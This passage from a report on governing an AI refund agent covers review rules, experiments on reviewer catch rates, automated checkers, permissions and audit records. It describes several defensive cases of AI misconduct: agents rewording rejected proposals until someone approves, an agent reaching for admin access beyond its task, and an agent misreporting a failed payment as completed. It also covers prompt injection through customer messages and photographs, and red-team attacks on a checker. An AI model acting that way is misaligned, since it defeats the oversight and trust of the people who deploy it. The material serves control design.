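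### The rule for refunds of £150 to £500

The retailer can now write the full rule for this class. All the details are invented, and times are in working hours, nine to five on weekdays.

1. **Scope.** The rule covers requests that total £150 to £500 on one order. Fraud flags, unclear returns terms and payment faults take a case out of the rule and into the matching row of the chart.
2. **Proposal.** The agent proposes to pay, pay in part, replace or refuse. It may not send money or tell the customer the outcome until a reviewer has approved.
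3. **What the reviewer sees.** The screen shows the customer's own words and photographs, the order, earlier refunds on it and the returns terms that applied on the date of purchase. The agent's proposal appears below them.
4. **Approval.** The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the proposal. Approval covers one customer, order, outcome, amount, card and message, and lasts until the end of the next working day. Any change needs a fresh approval.
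5. **Silence.** If no reviewer has answered after four hours, the system holds the payment and cancels the proposal, so that a late click cannot release the money. It alerts the duty manager and tells the customer about the delay. A reviewer may still decide, but only on a fresh proposal. After one working day the decision passes to the duty manager, and after two to the head of customer service.
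6. **Disagreement.** The reviewer prevails over the agent. The fraud team may stop a payment at any time before the money leaves, even after approval, and the case then moves to the fraud class. If two reviewers disagree, the duty manager decides.
7. **Reopening.** The agent may resubmit a rejected case once, and only with new facts. The new proposal must show the earlier rejection. A customer may ask for a different reviewer, and the duty manager may reopen any case.
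8. **Carrying out.** The agent makes the approved payment and sends the approved message. If the payment service does not confirm a payment, the agent checks whether the money has left before trying again. If it can't tell, it leaves the payment on hold for the engineer on duty.
9. **Accountability.** The head of customer service answers for every outcome, including delays.

The rules limit resubmission because an agent can do what human colleagues rarely do, which is reword a rejected proposal and send it back many times in an hour until a tired or different reviewer accepts it.

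The four-hour hold is the most debatable part of the rule. With the invented error rates used earlier, letting the agent pay a £300 refund without review costs the retailer about £5 more on average than reviewing it. If ten such requests a day went unanswered, paying them automatically would cost about £50 extra a day, and customers would get their money sooner. But fraudsters could learn to send claims when reviewers are busiest, and staff could clear a backlog by ignoring it. Automatic approval would also let the agent's refusals go out unchecked. A hold avoids these problems but delays payment to customers who are owed money, so the rule limits how long each person has to decide.

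Under this rule, the coat proposal that arrived at four o'clock on Friday lapses at noon on Monday. If a reviewer clicks "approve" at one o'clock, no money moves. The agent prepares a new proposal that accounts for the customer's request on Saturday for a replacement. If the reviewer doesn't decide by four o'clock, the case passes to the duty manager.

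## Checking that reviewers can do their part

The rule for refunds of £150 to £500 works only if reviewers read each case before they click "approve". The retailer's invented figures are based on reviewers catching four in five of the agent's mistakes, which would cut the error rate from 2.5% to 0.5%. Assigning a reviewer doesn't guarantee that catch rate. In experiments published in 2026, people caught a smaller share of mistakes, ranging from about one in seven to three in four.

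### How many mistakes people catch

The largest of these experiments concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Its users can approve commands one at a time or leave approval to "auto mode", an automated checker that blocks commands it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two methods.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

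Testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many times the two disagreed, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker stopped alone.

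One reason to be careful with these figures is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were obviously dangerous. The announcement also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would score 100%.

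Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern, but the gap is smaller. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They probably wanted some of the ones they allowed, since 88% of this group let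 the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. It referred all seven of the actions that went too far, but participants still approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance, mostly telling the assistant to ask. Its members each answered about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Cutting the number of requests did not make people better at judging those that remained.

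### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer may miss a mistake because the screen hides it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

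The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text linked to its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these rates are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

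For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an improved checklist and compared it with the standard display. Participants gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 (77.1%) with the checklist and 35 out of 48 (72.9%) with the standard display, a difference too small to mean much. Judging by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They found errors faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

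*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a larger effect. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests from an agent, six of which were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
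| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people facts they had lacked. The further gain from rearranging those facts could be due to chance. This fits the third Magentic-UI study, where both displays contained the agent's full record. The retailer should therefore make sure the screen shows the returns terms, which were missing in the coat case, before it spends money on layout. The fullest screens also roughly doubled the time per decision, so a team that improves its screens may be able to check fewer requests.

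People caught the most mistakes in the experiments that had the most to find. Half of the requests in the screen experiment were unsafe, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's went too far, but Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command in a whole session. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity made people miss mistakes. Still, the retailer's reviewers would be most like Anthropic's testers, because a reviewer who checks 40 requests a day would see about one mistake if the agent gets 2.5% of them wrong. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, the retailer's cost rule would justify a £1 review only for refunds above about £294, instead of £50.

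### How scrutiny fades

Anthropic's testers became less careful as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The checker's rejection rate did not change with session length.

Something similar may happen over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later parts of each person's record. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

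Reviewers may instead have approved more AI-written code because the agents got better. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and if it improved, approving more of it was reasonable. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months. The AI-written changes hadn't become smaller either. The drop in comments makes fading attention more likely, but not certain.

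A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can come from trust, but also from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions through automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the user's files.

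Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns fatigue into a formula. Let ℓ be the number of requests a reviewer has received and *C* the number they can handle before they tire. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches every danger up to request *C*. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a danger in the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

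Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. An AI model scored each action for risk, and a threshold on the score determined which ones went to the simulated reviewer. The remaining actions ran without review.

| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Share of actions sent for review at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that got through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that got through when everything went to review |
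|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending the reviewer all requests let more dangerous ones through than sending a selection. Routine requests used up the period in which the reviewer was still reliable, so some dangerous requests were reviewed only after that period had ended.

This result comes from a simulation with no real reviewers. Turan assumed that people tire in this way, so the result cannot confirm that they do. The formula also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The model does not support a rule of never exceeding capacity. With a capacity of ten, the best threshold still sent about 80 actions to the reviewer, because a tired person who catches one danger in five is better than no check. The narrower lesson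 is that reviewing a harmless request is a problem if it takes attention away from a harmful one.

### Blame without control

If reviewers miss most mistakes, their approval gives little protection, but it does give investigators someone to hold responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A *moral crumple zone* forms when responsibility for a failure falls on a person who had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver. According to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

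The Uber crash in Arizona is only a partial example of someone being blamed for a failure they had little chance of preventing, because the safety driver had been negligent. A retailer could easily put its reviewers in that position by giving each of them 200 refunds a day with a one-line summary of each, then disciplining whoever approved a bad one.

Lee and colleagues found a related problem in ordinary work, which they call *accountability-authority asymmetry*: workers have to answer for outcomes that an AI system now has the authority to decide. Some of the bank staff had seen loan refusals that ignored how a bankruptcy was linked to medical insurance or a natural disaster, but the system gave them little opportunity to add that information or change the result. The study is based on 16 interviews, so it shows how the problem arises but not how common it is.

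Even staff with formal authority may hesitate to use it. A recruiting director told the researchers that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The retailer would create the same pressure if staff could approve a refund with one click but had to explain a rejection in writing. It can instead ask for a short reason in both cases.

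Lee and colleagues recommend asking, before deployment, where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what those workers will need. Refund reviewers will need, among other things, a way to act on what they find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool or switch to manual working. A reviewer who spots the missing returns period should be able to correct the coat refusal and pause all refusals that depend on that period.

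### Changing the reviewer's job

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many ways to support reviewers. The paper draws on earlier research about automation and does not test the measures. The evidence for each measure is uneven.

One option is to replace many small approvals with fewer, larger ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. People seem to engage more with a plan, where they can see what the agent is trying to achieve. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught a mistake, and most single commands are probably harmless. Fewer requests can also leave people no more careful, as in Yan's third group. The retailer could show a reviewer all the day's refusals that rely on the same clause, which would make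 a misread clause easier to notice. It should not add a button that approves the whole group.

*Planted errors* are mistakes that an organization inserts into the reviewer's queue to see whether anyone catches them. Anthropic's experiment used them and showed that they can reveal a weakness that approval rates don't show. There is much less evidence that they keep reviewers alert. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have ample time. If they catch an error only when they have ample time, the workload is the problem. If they miss it both times, they probably lack information or training.

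The retailer could plant five wrong proposals a day, such as a refund to a different card or a refusal that ignores the extended returns period. The payment tool must recognize these proposals and never pay them. After 20 working days the team would have seen 100. If it caught 80, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to check the assumption that reviewers catch four in five. Each reviewer would have seen only about 33, so individual rates would be far less certain. That is one reason not to use the results to rank staff. Another, which Mitchell and colleagues raise, is that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may adjust their work to what is measured. The retailer should tell reviewers that some cases are planted and use the results to change workloads and screens. It can also use them as evidence before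 launch.

Rotation is a plausible response to the changes Yu and colleagues measured. They recommend it, along with a second look at long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for three of the four, although the numbers were small. Moving a reviewer from one agent to another may therefore change little. The retailer could instead have each reviewer spend one day a week handling refunds from start to finish without the agent. This would also keep up the skills they need to judge its work, but it would leave them less time for review.

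Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval has the simplest justification but almost no direct evidence. A reviewer with a target for closed requests benefits from approving quickly, and so does a developer who wants to finish a task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and ensuring that the reviewer does not benefit from approval. For refunds, the retailer also has to consider who gains from a refusal. Reviewers whose bonuses depended on keeping refund costs down would have a reason to approve the agent's wrongful refusals.

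### Handing review to an automated checker

The results from Claude Code make it reasonable to ask why a person should review routine actions at all, since an automated checker does not tire and can examine every case. In a separate test in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from reduced the unsafe actions one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. It also stopped some legitimate work, reducing completed harmless tasks from 104 to 100 out of 120.

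Checkers also miss some violations. This monitor caught 95% of violations visible in a single action, but 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode with artificial examples. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't describe normal use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

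A checker can also share the agent's mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that language models used as judges may make errors that correlate with those of the system they judge. If the agent and its checker both read instructions that omit the extended returns period, both will wrongly conclude that it is too late to return the coat. A check against the order record or the published returns terms would be more independent than a second model with the same instructions.

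The retailer can have software confirm that the card matches the purchase, that nobody has already refunded the order, and that the total does not exceed the price paid. A reviewer can then concentrate on whether a torn lining is a fault. The monitor in the file experiment could return "unknown" when evidence was missing, and its designers suggest passing these cases to a person and stating what is missing. In Yan's experiment, though, people approved nearly half of the excessive actions that a model had referred to them. A referral should therefore explain what looks wrong, and the retailer should measure how people respond to it.

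Someone must also be accountable for the checker's misses, since the checker itself cannot be. In Anthropic's experiment there were 116. If the retailer replaces a reviewer with a checker, the assignment changes, because the agent now decides and the software can veto its decisions. The head of customer service stays accountable for the refunds, including those the checker wrongly allowed. The head of engineering can answer for choosing the checker, setting its rules and approving new versions, while a supplier may be responsible for repairs. A reviewer who never saw the case should not be held accountable for it.

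The retailer also needs a named person to inspect a sample of what the checker allows, because the checker's misses do not trigger alerts. No matter how accurate it is, the checker does not count as the human involvement that can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

### How many reviewers the retailer needs

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load for each person, level of risk and period. The retailer has set a limit of 40 requests per person per day, which allows at most 12 minutes for each request in a nine-to-five day. The calculation below uses the invented figures from earlier sections.

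| | Line at £50 | Line at £150 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that need review each day | 90 + 80 + 30 = 200 | 80 + 30 = 110 |
| What three reviewers can check | 120 | 120 |
| Difference | 80 too many | 10 to spare |
| Reviewers needed | 200 ÷ 40 = 5 | 110 ÷ 40 = 2.75, so 3 |

With a £50 line and no new staff, each reviewer would have about 67 requests a day and about seven minutes for each. If Turan's formula fit these reviewers, with a capacity of 40, their reliability would fall to 46% by the last request of the day.

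The retailer can hire two more reviewers or move the line to £150. Two more reviewers would cost £240 a day, at £120 each, and prevent about £160 of losses on the 80 extra requests, so moving the line is better on these figures, but the agent would then decide most requests between £50 and £150 alone. The line in the chart is already at £150, except that reviewers also get ten of those requests to fill their spare time.

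That leaves no spare capacity for busy days. If requests arrive independently and average 110 a day, more than 120 will arrive on about one day in six. Five reviewers with an average of 200 requests a day would fall behind on nearly half of days, so hiring two people would be the bare minimum. The retailer should change "ten requests" in the chart to "up to ten" and count the five planted errors toward that limit. Reviewers would then check five requests from the £50 to £150 band on a quiet day and none on a busy one.

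A reviewer's absence is harder to handle, because the other two can check only 80 requests and 30 are left over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists three responses to an overload: slow the agent down, pause its less important work, or add reviewers. Slowing the agent would delay refunds that customers are owed, so the retailer would do better to train two people from other teams to step in. It should also track the age of the oldest waiting request, the time spent on each case and the share of proposals that reviewers reject, since the queue may be moving quickly only because reviewers have stopped reading the proposals.

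The limit of 40 requests a day per reviewer is an assumption. If reviewers catch four in five planted errors at 30 requests a day but only half at 40, the team's real capacity is 90 requests a day, and even a £150 line would give it 20 too many.

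## Enforcing the assignment through permissions and records

If tests show that the retailer's reviewers can check only 90 requests a day, the retailer will have to move the £150 line in its chart. The payment software will keep applying the old line until someone changes its settings too. Each row of the chart therefore needs a matching software control, and each decision needs a record of the rules that applied at the time.

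### A separate identity for the agent

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a company launching a purchasing agent. To save time, its engineers reuse a service account (a login meant for software) with broad rights to buy. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's delegated authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices and changes to suppliers' bank details. Staff struggle to work out what happened from chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

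Giving the agent its own login distinguishes its actions from everyone else's. Shared decisions depend on this, because if the refund agent worked through a reviewer's login, the payment service couldn't tell the reviewer's approval from the agent's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists shared credentials among several old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

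An agent usually proves its permissions with a *token*, a digital pass that it presents with each request. A basic token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies one gains the agent's permissions. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, cover narrow tasks and work with only one service. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes linking an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking it at every critical operation. The retailer could then block a new model version from paying refunds until the head of engineering has approved it.

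### Turning rows into operating limits

An agent's *operating limits* are the actions, amounts, data and tools it may use, and the conditions under which it must stop or escalate. Cuneo and colleagues call these limits the Agent Operating Envelope, and also include the accounts and counterparties the agent may deal with, how long its mandate lasts, and what would cause the organization to withdraw it.

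For the invented retailer, the eight rows of the chart might become these controls:

| Row of the chart | Control in software |
|---|---|
| Under £50 | The payment service accepts the agent's refund, but only to the original card |
| £50 up to £150, except up to ten requests a day | The same, unless the queue has picked the request for review |
| £150 to £500, plus those ten requests | The service rejects the agent's refund unless a reviewer's login has approved it |
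| Exceptions and unclear policy | Only the duty manager's login can release the payment |
| Above £500 or flagged for fraud | The service rejects every refund from the agent, and a reviewer makes the payment |
| Payment service fault | The agent's payments stop until the engineer on duty resumes them |
| Changes to the agent's refund instructions or limits | Engineers can draft a change, but it takes effect only when the head of customer service approves it |
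| Moving to a new model version | The agent's credentials do not work with the new version until the head of engineering approves it |

These approval gates belong in the payment service, not in the agent's instructions. An instruction such as "ask a reviewer above £150" works only if the agent follows it, and a customer's message might persuade the agent not to. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that, wherever feasible, the enforcement of consequential prohibitions should not depend on how the agent interprets them. In their fictional bank, the agent has no credential to bypass the gate.

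The agent also shouldn't control the facts that determine which row applies. If it could edit the order value or clear a fraud flag, it could move a request into a class where it decides alone. The payment service should therefore read these facts from the order record, which the agent can read but not change.

The row for exceptions is the hardest to enforce, because software cannot reliably recognize when a policy is unclear. It could flag any mention of a death, which would help with the widow's request, but otherwise the control depends on the agent's own judgement.

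None of the payment controls would have stopped the wrongful refusal of the £300 coat, because a refusal involves no payment, so the messaging tool needs a gate as well. For requests of £150 to £500, it could let the agent send a standard notice of delay but hold any other message until a reviewer approves it.

### Caps and withdrawal

A limit on each payment does not stop small errors from adding up. As an invented example, suppose the agent pays 800 refunds a day averaging £20 and 80 averaging £90, spread evenly over ten hours. It pays £2,320 an hour. If it starts overpaying each of the smaller refunds by £10, the hourly total rises by £800 to £3,120.

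| Cap | Time until the cap stops payments | Overpaid by then |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 a day | About 9 hours 37 minutes | About £7,700 |
| £3,000 an hour | About 58 minutes | About £770 |

The hourly cap limits the loss much better, but it will also stop payments in a busy hour after a sale, and someone will have to decide whether to lift the cap. The retailer assigned decisions about cumulative totals to a person, but an engineer configuring these controls will find that its chart has no row naming that person and none for pausing and restarting the agent.

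The retailer also needs a way to withdraw the agent's authority quickly. At 88 refunds an hour, a token that lasts 15 minutes could let through another 22 payments after someone pauses the agent, and one that lasts all day could let through hundreds. The payment service can avoid this by checking a central list of valid credentials before every payment, although payments will then stop whenever the list is unavailable. Cuneo and colleagues accept similar interruptions in their fictional bank, which blocks new payments if it loses a required control or its durable record of actions.

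Withdrawing authority should be easier than extending it. In Cuneo and colleagues' method, a protective response can narrow or suspend the agent's activity, but any expansion requires a new decision. A reviewer at the retailer can therefore pause the agent at once, but only the head of customer service can raise its limit from £150 to £200.

### What a user can grant

IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a reviewer who can approve refunds up to £500 could not authorize the agent to pay £800. Engineers could break this rule, because they may have the technical access to set any limit but no authority to approve refunds.

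A refund agent's limit has to come from the authority of the head of customer service, who grants the agent its powers on the retailer's behalf, not from the customer who makes the request.

IMDA's rule limits an agent's permissions to those of its user, which may be far more than the task needs. Anthropic describes an internal case where an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the automated checker blocked it. If the employee was an administrator, IMDA's rule alone would have allowed Claude to use that role. An agent's permissions should therefore be based on the classes of decisions assigned to it, with the user's own authority as an upper limit.

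### Agents that hand work to other agents

The retailer might later add an agent that examines photographs and another that makes payments. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a photograph, and the photograph agent passes it to the payment agent as a request to refund £400. If the payment agent checks only its own permissions, which allow refunds up to £500, it may pay.

One remedy is to limit each request to what every participant in the chain may do. If *P*₀ is the authority that the head of customer service has delegated, and *P*₁ to *Pₙ* are the permissions of the agents that handle the request, the permissions that apply to it are:

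*P* = *P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Pₙ*

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions common to all the sets apply. The photograph agent may read orders and pictures but may not pay, so a payment it initiates would fail. For a legitimate refund, the refund agent would request the photograph agent's findings and then send its own request to the payment agent.

This only works if the payment service has a record of the whole chain. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, existing methods can support one party acting for another but don't fully cover agent A delegating to B, which then calls on C. It can become unclear along the way who is acting, who is accountable and what each agent is permitted to do. NIST mentions *transaction tokens*, a specification designed to carry this information through the chain and reduce authority at each handover.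 The retailer could meanwhile reject any request that has been handed over more than once. The head of customer service would remain accountable for the refund however many agents handled it.

### The state of identity standards

There is still no complete standard for agent identity, but several older standards cover parts of the problem. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, listed candidates for a demonstration project. They include:

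| Standard | What it does | Possible use by the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens that grant access to a service | Let the agent pay refunds without a reviewer's password |
| SPIFFE | Gives running software a cryptographic identity | Confirm that a request comes from the refund agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Remove a retired agent's accounts everywhere |
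| NGAC | Decides access from attributes of users, objects and policies | Apply different rules to different decision classes |

The paper also requested help with unsolved problems, including how to give an agent the minimum permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to link an agent's identity to the person who approves its action, and how to make logs tamper-proof.

It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That description of a November conference session still called the demonstration project "planned". By then NIST (2026) had finalized guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover issuing, verifying and revoking them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*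 (2026), the second post in its series on agent identity.

A specialist group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the infrastructure that agents rely on was still maturing. In August, the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

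NIST's planned project initially excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which leaves a gap for retailers whose customers may use their own agents to request refunds. If an agent logs in with the customer's password, the retailer may not be able to tell it from the customer. The retailer's payment limits still work because they depend on the order and the card, not on who sent the request.

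### The record of a decision

An access log may show that an agent had permission to make a payment, but not whether it should have had it. Enterprise Security Tech, a security news site, describes scenarios where a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. An investigator can spot this only by comparing the payment with the assignment in force at the time.

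The record should include the decision class, the owner at the time, and the versions of the assignment, model and instructions. It also needs to show what the agent and the reviewer each saw. If they saw the returns policy, for example, the record must keep a copy or point to a fixed version, because the policy may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

Below is an invented record for a pair of boots.

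| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | R-20417: £180 boots with a split sole |
| Decision class | £150 to £500 |
| Decision owner and accountable person | Reviewer 2; head of customer service |
| Assignment | Version 4 |
| Agent | Refund agent, model version 2.3, instructions version 17 |
| What the agent saw | The customer's message, two photographs, the order and version 9 of the returns terms |
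| What the agent proposed | A full refund of £180 to the original card because the boots are faulty |
| What the reviewer saw | The same material, with the proposal below it; the reviewer opened both photographs |
| Approval | Reviewer 2 at 14:05, for the proposed refund and message, valid until 17:00 the next working day |
| What the agent attempted | £180 at 14:06, with no confirmation; £180 again at 14:21, after a check found that no money had left |
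| What took effect | One payment of £180 at 14:21, under payment reference P-88310; message sent at 14:22 |
| The agent's own account | "Refund of £180 paid at 14:06" |

The last entry is wrong because the agent treated its first attempt as a completed payment. If the retailer had built its record from the agent's summaries, the record would show the wrong payment time and omit the failed attempt. Cuneo and colleagues require the bank to count the task as complete only if the agent's report that it sent a payment matches the payment system's result.

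The agent's account is still useful evidence of what it treated as true. Investigators can compare it with the payment record, provided that each system writes its own entries. The queue records the class and owner, the review screen records what it displayed, and the payment service records what took effect. The agent can add to its own account but cannot edit any entry, including its earlier ones.

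Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions also want records to distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. In the boots record, the approval shows what the person intended, and the two payment attempts show what the agent did.

The retailer should open a record when a request arrives rather than when it pays. Otherwise, refused and forgotten requests will be missing from the records investigators check first. Cuneo and colleagues do not require organizations to keep a model's hidden reasoning or to retain sensitive data indiscriminately. For example, the retailer can delete a customer's photographs after a set period, but if it keeps only a sample of its records to save storage, it must still keep every payment record.

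### How authority drifts

Permissions can stop matching the chart without anyone deciding to change the assignment. An engineer might raise the agent's limit for a January sale and forget to lower it, or give the agent access to full customer histories to fix a fault. NIST calls the gradual build-up of access "entitlements creep" and lists it among the problems that agents are likely to make worse.

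The best figures on how people loosen control over an agent come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

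Anthropic suggests that experienced Claude users are moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which does not necessarily mean they are giving up oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 32% of cases. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

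The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Users who approve each action can reject the ones they object to, but once they turn on automatic approval, they can object only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected less often overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that some people may turn on automatic approval because they never wanted the manual default. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

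Figures from June 2026 point more towards erosion. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let Claude run some commands without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run anything through Python. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

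A person who writes the permission rule "allow Python" may have wanted only to stop answering approval requests for one harmless script. The rule also covers a script that deletes files, and it still applies months later when the person has forgotten it. Ordinary approvals did little to stop dangerous commands in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, so removing them may reduce safety only slightly if something better replaces them. But a standing rule removes the approval request without adding another check. Anthropic's auto mode partly addresses this by ignoring very broad rules, though they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

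Learning and erosion are probably both happening, and the published figures cannot separate them. Doing so would require measuring how many harmful actions experienced users stop, as well as how often they interrupt. The February figures also transfer poorly to refunds. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. Interrupting after a refund has gone out is too late to stop the payment.

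### Comparing live permissions with the chart

The retailer can detect drift without determining its cause. Authority has drifted if the agent's limit rises and the chart stays the same, even if the new limit is sensible. When the head of customer service instead raises the limit after measuring the agent's errors, and records a new version of the assignment, the change reflects something the retailer has learned.

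To check for this, engineers need a version of the chart that software can read. Let *W* be the set of permissions it contains and *L* the set of live permissions in the payment service, queue, messaging tool and other systems. Each night, a program can list two differences:

- *L* ∖ *W*, the permissions that exist in practice but not in the chart
- *W* ∖ *L*, the permissions in the chart that nobody has set up or that have stopped working.

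The first list shows excess authority. The second matters because staff who cannot do an assigned job tend to work around the controls, such as by borrowing a colleague's login. A nightly report might contain the following invented entries.

| In the chart | In the live system | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone up to £150 | The limit is £200, left over from a sale | Restore £150 and review the refunds above it |
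| Only the head of customer service can approve a change to the limits | Three engineers can also approve one | Remove their access |
| The deputy duty manager can decide exceptions | The deputy's login cannot release payments | Grant the missing permission |
| The agent runs on model version 2.3 | The supplier has moved it to 2.4 | Pause the agent or return to 2.3 |

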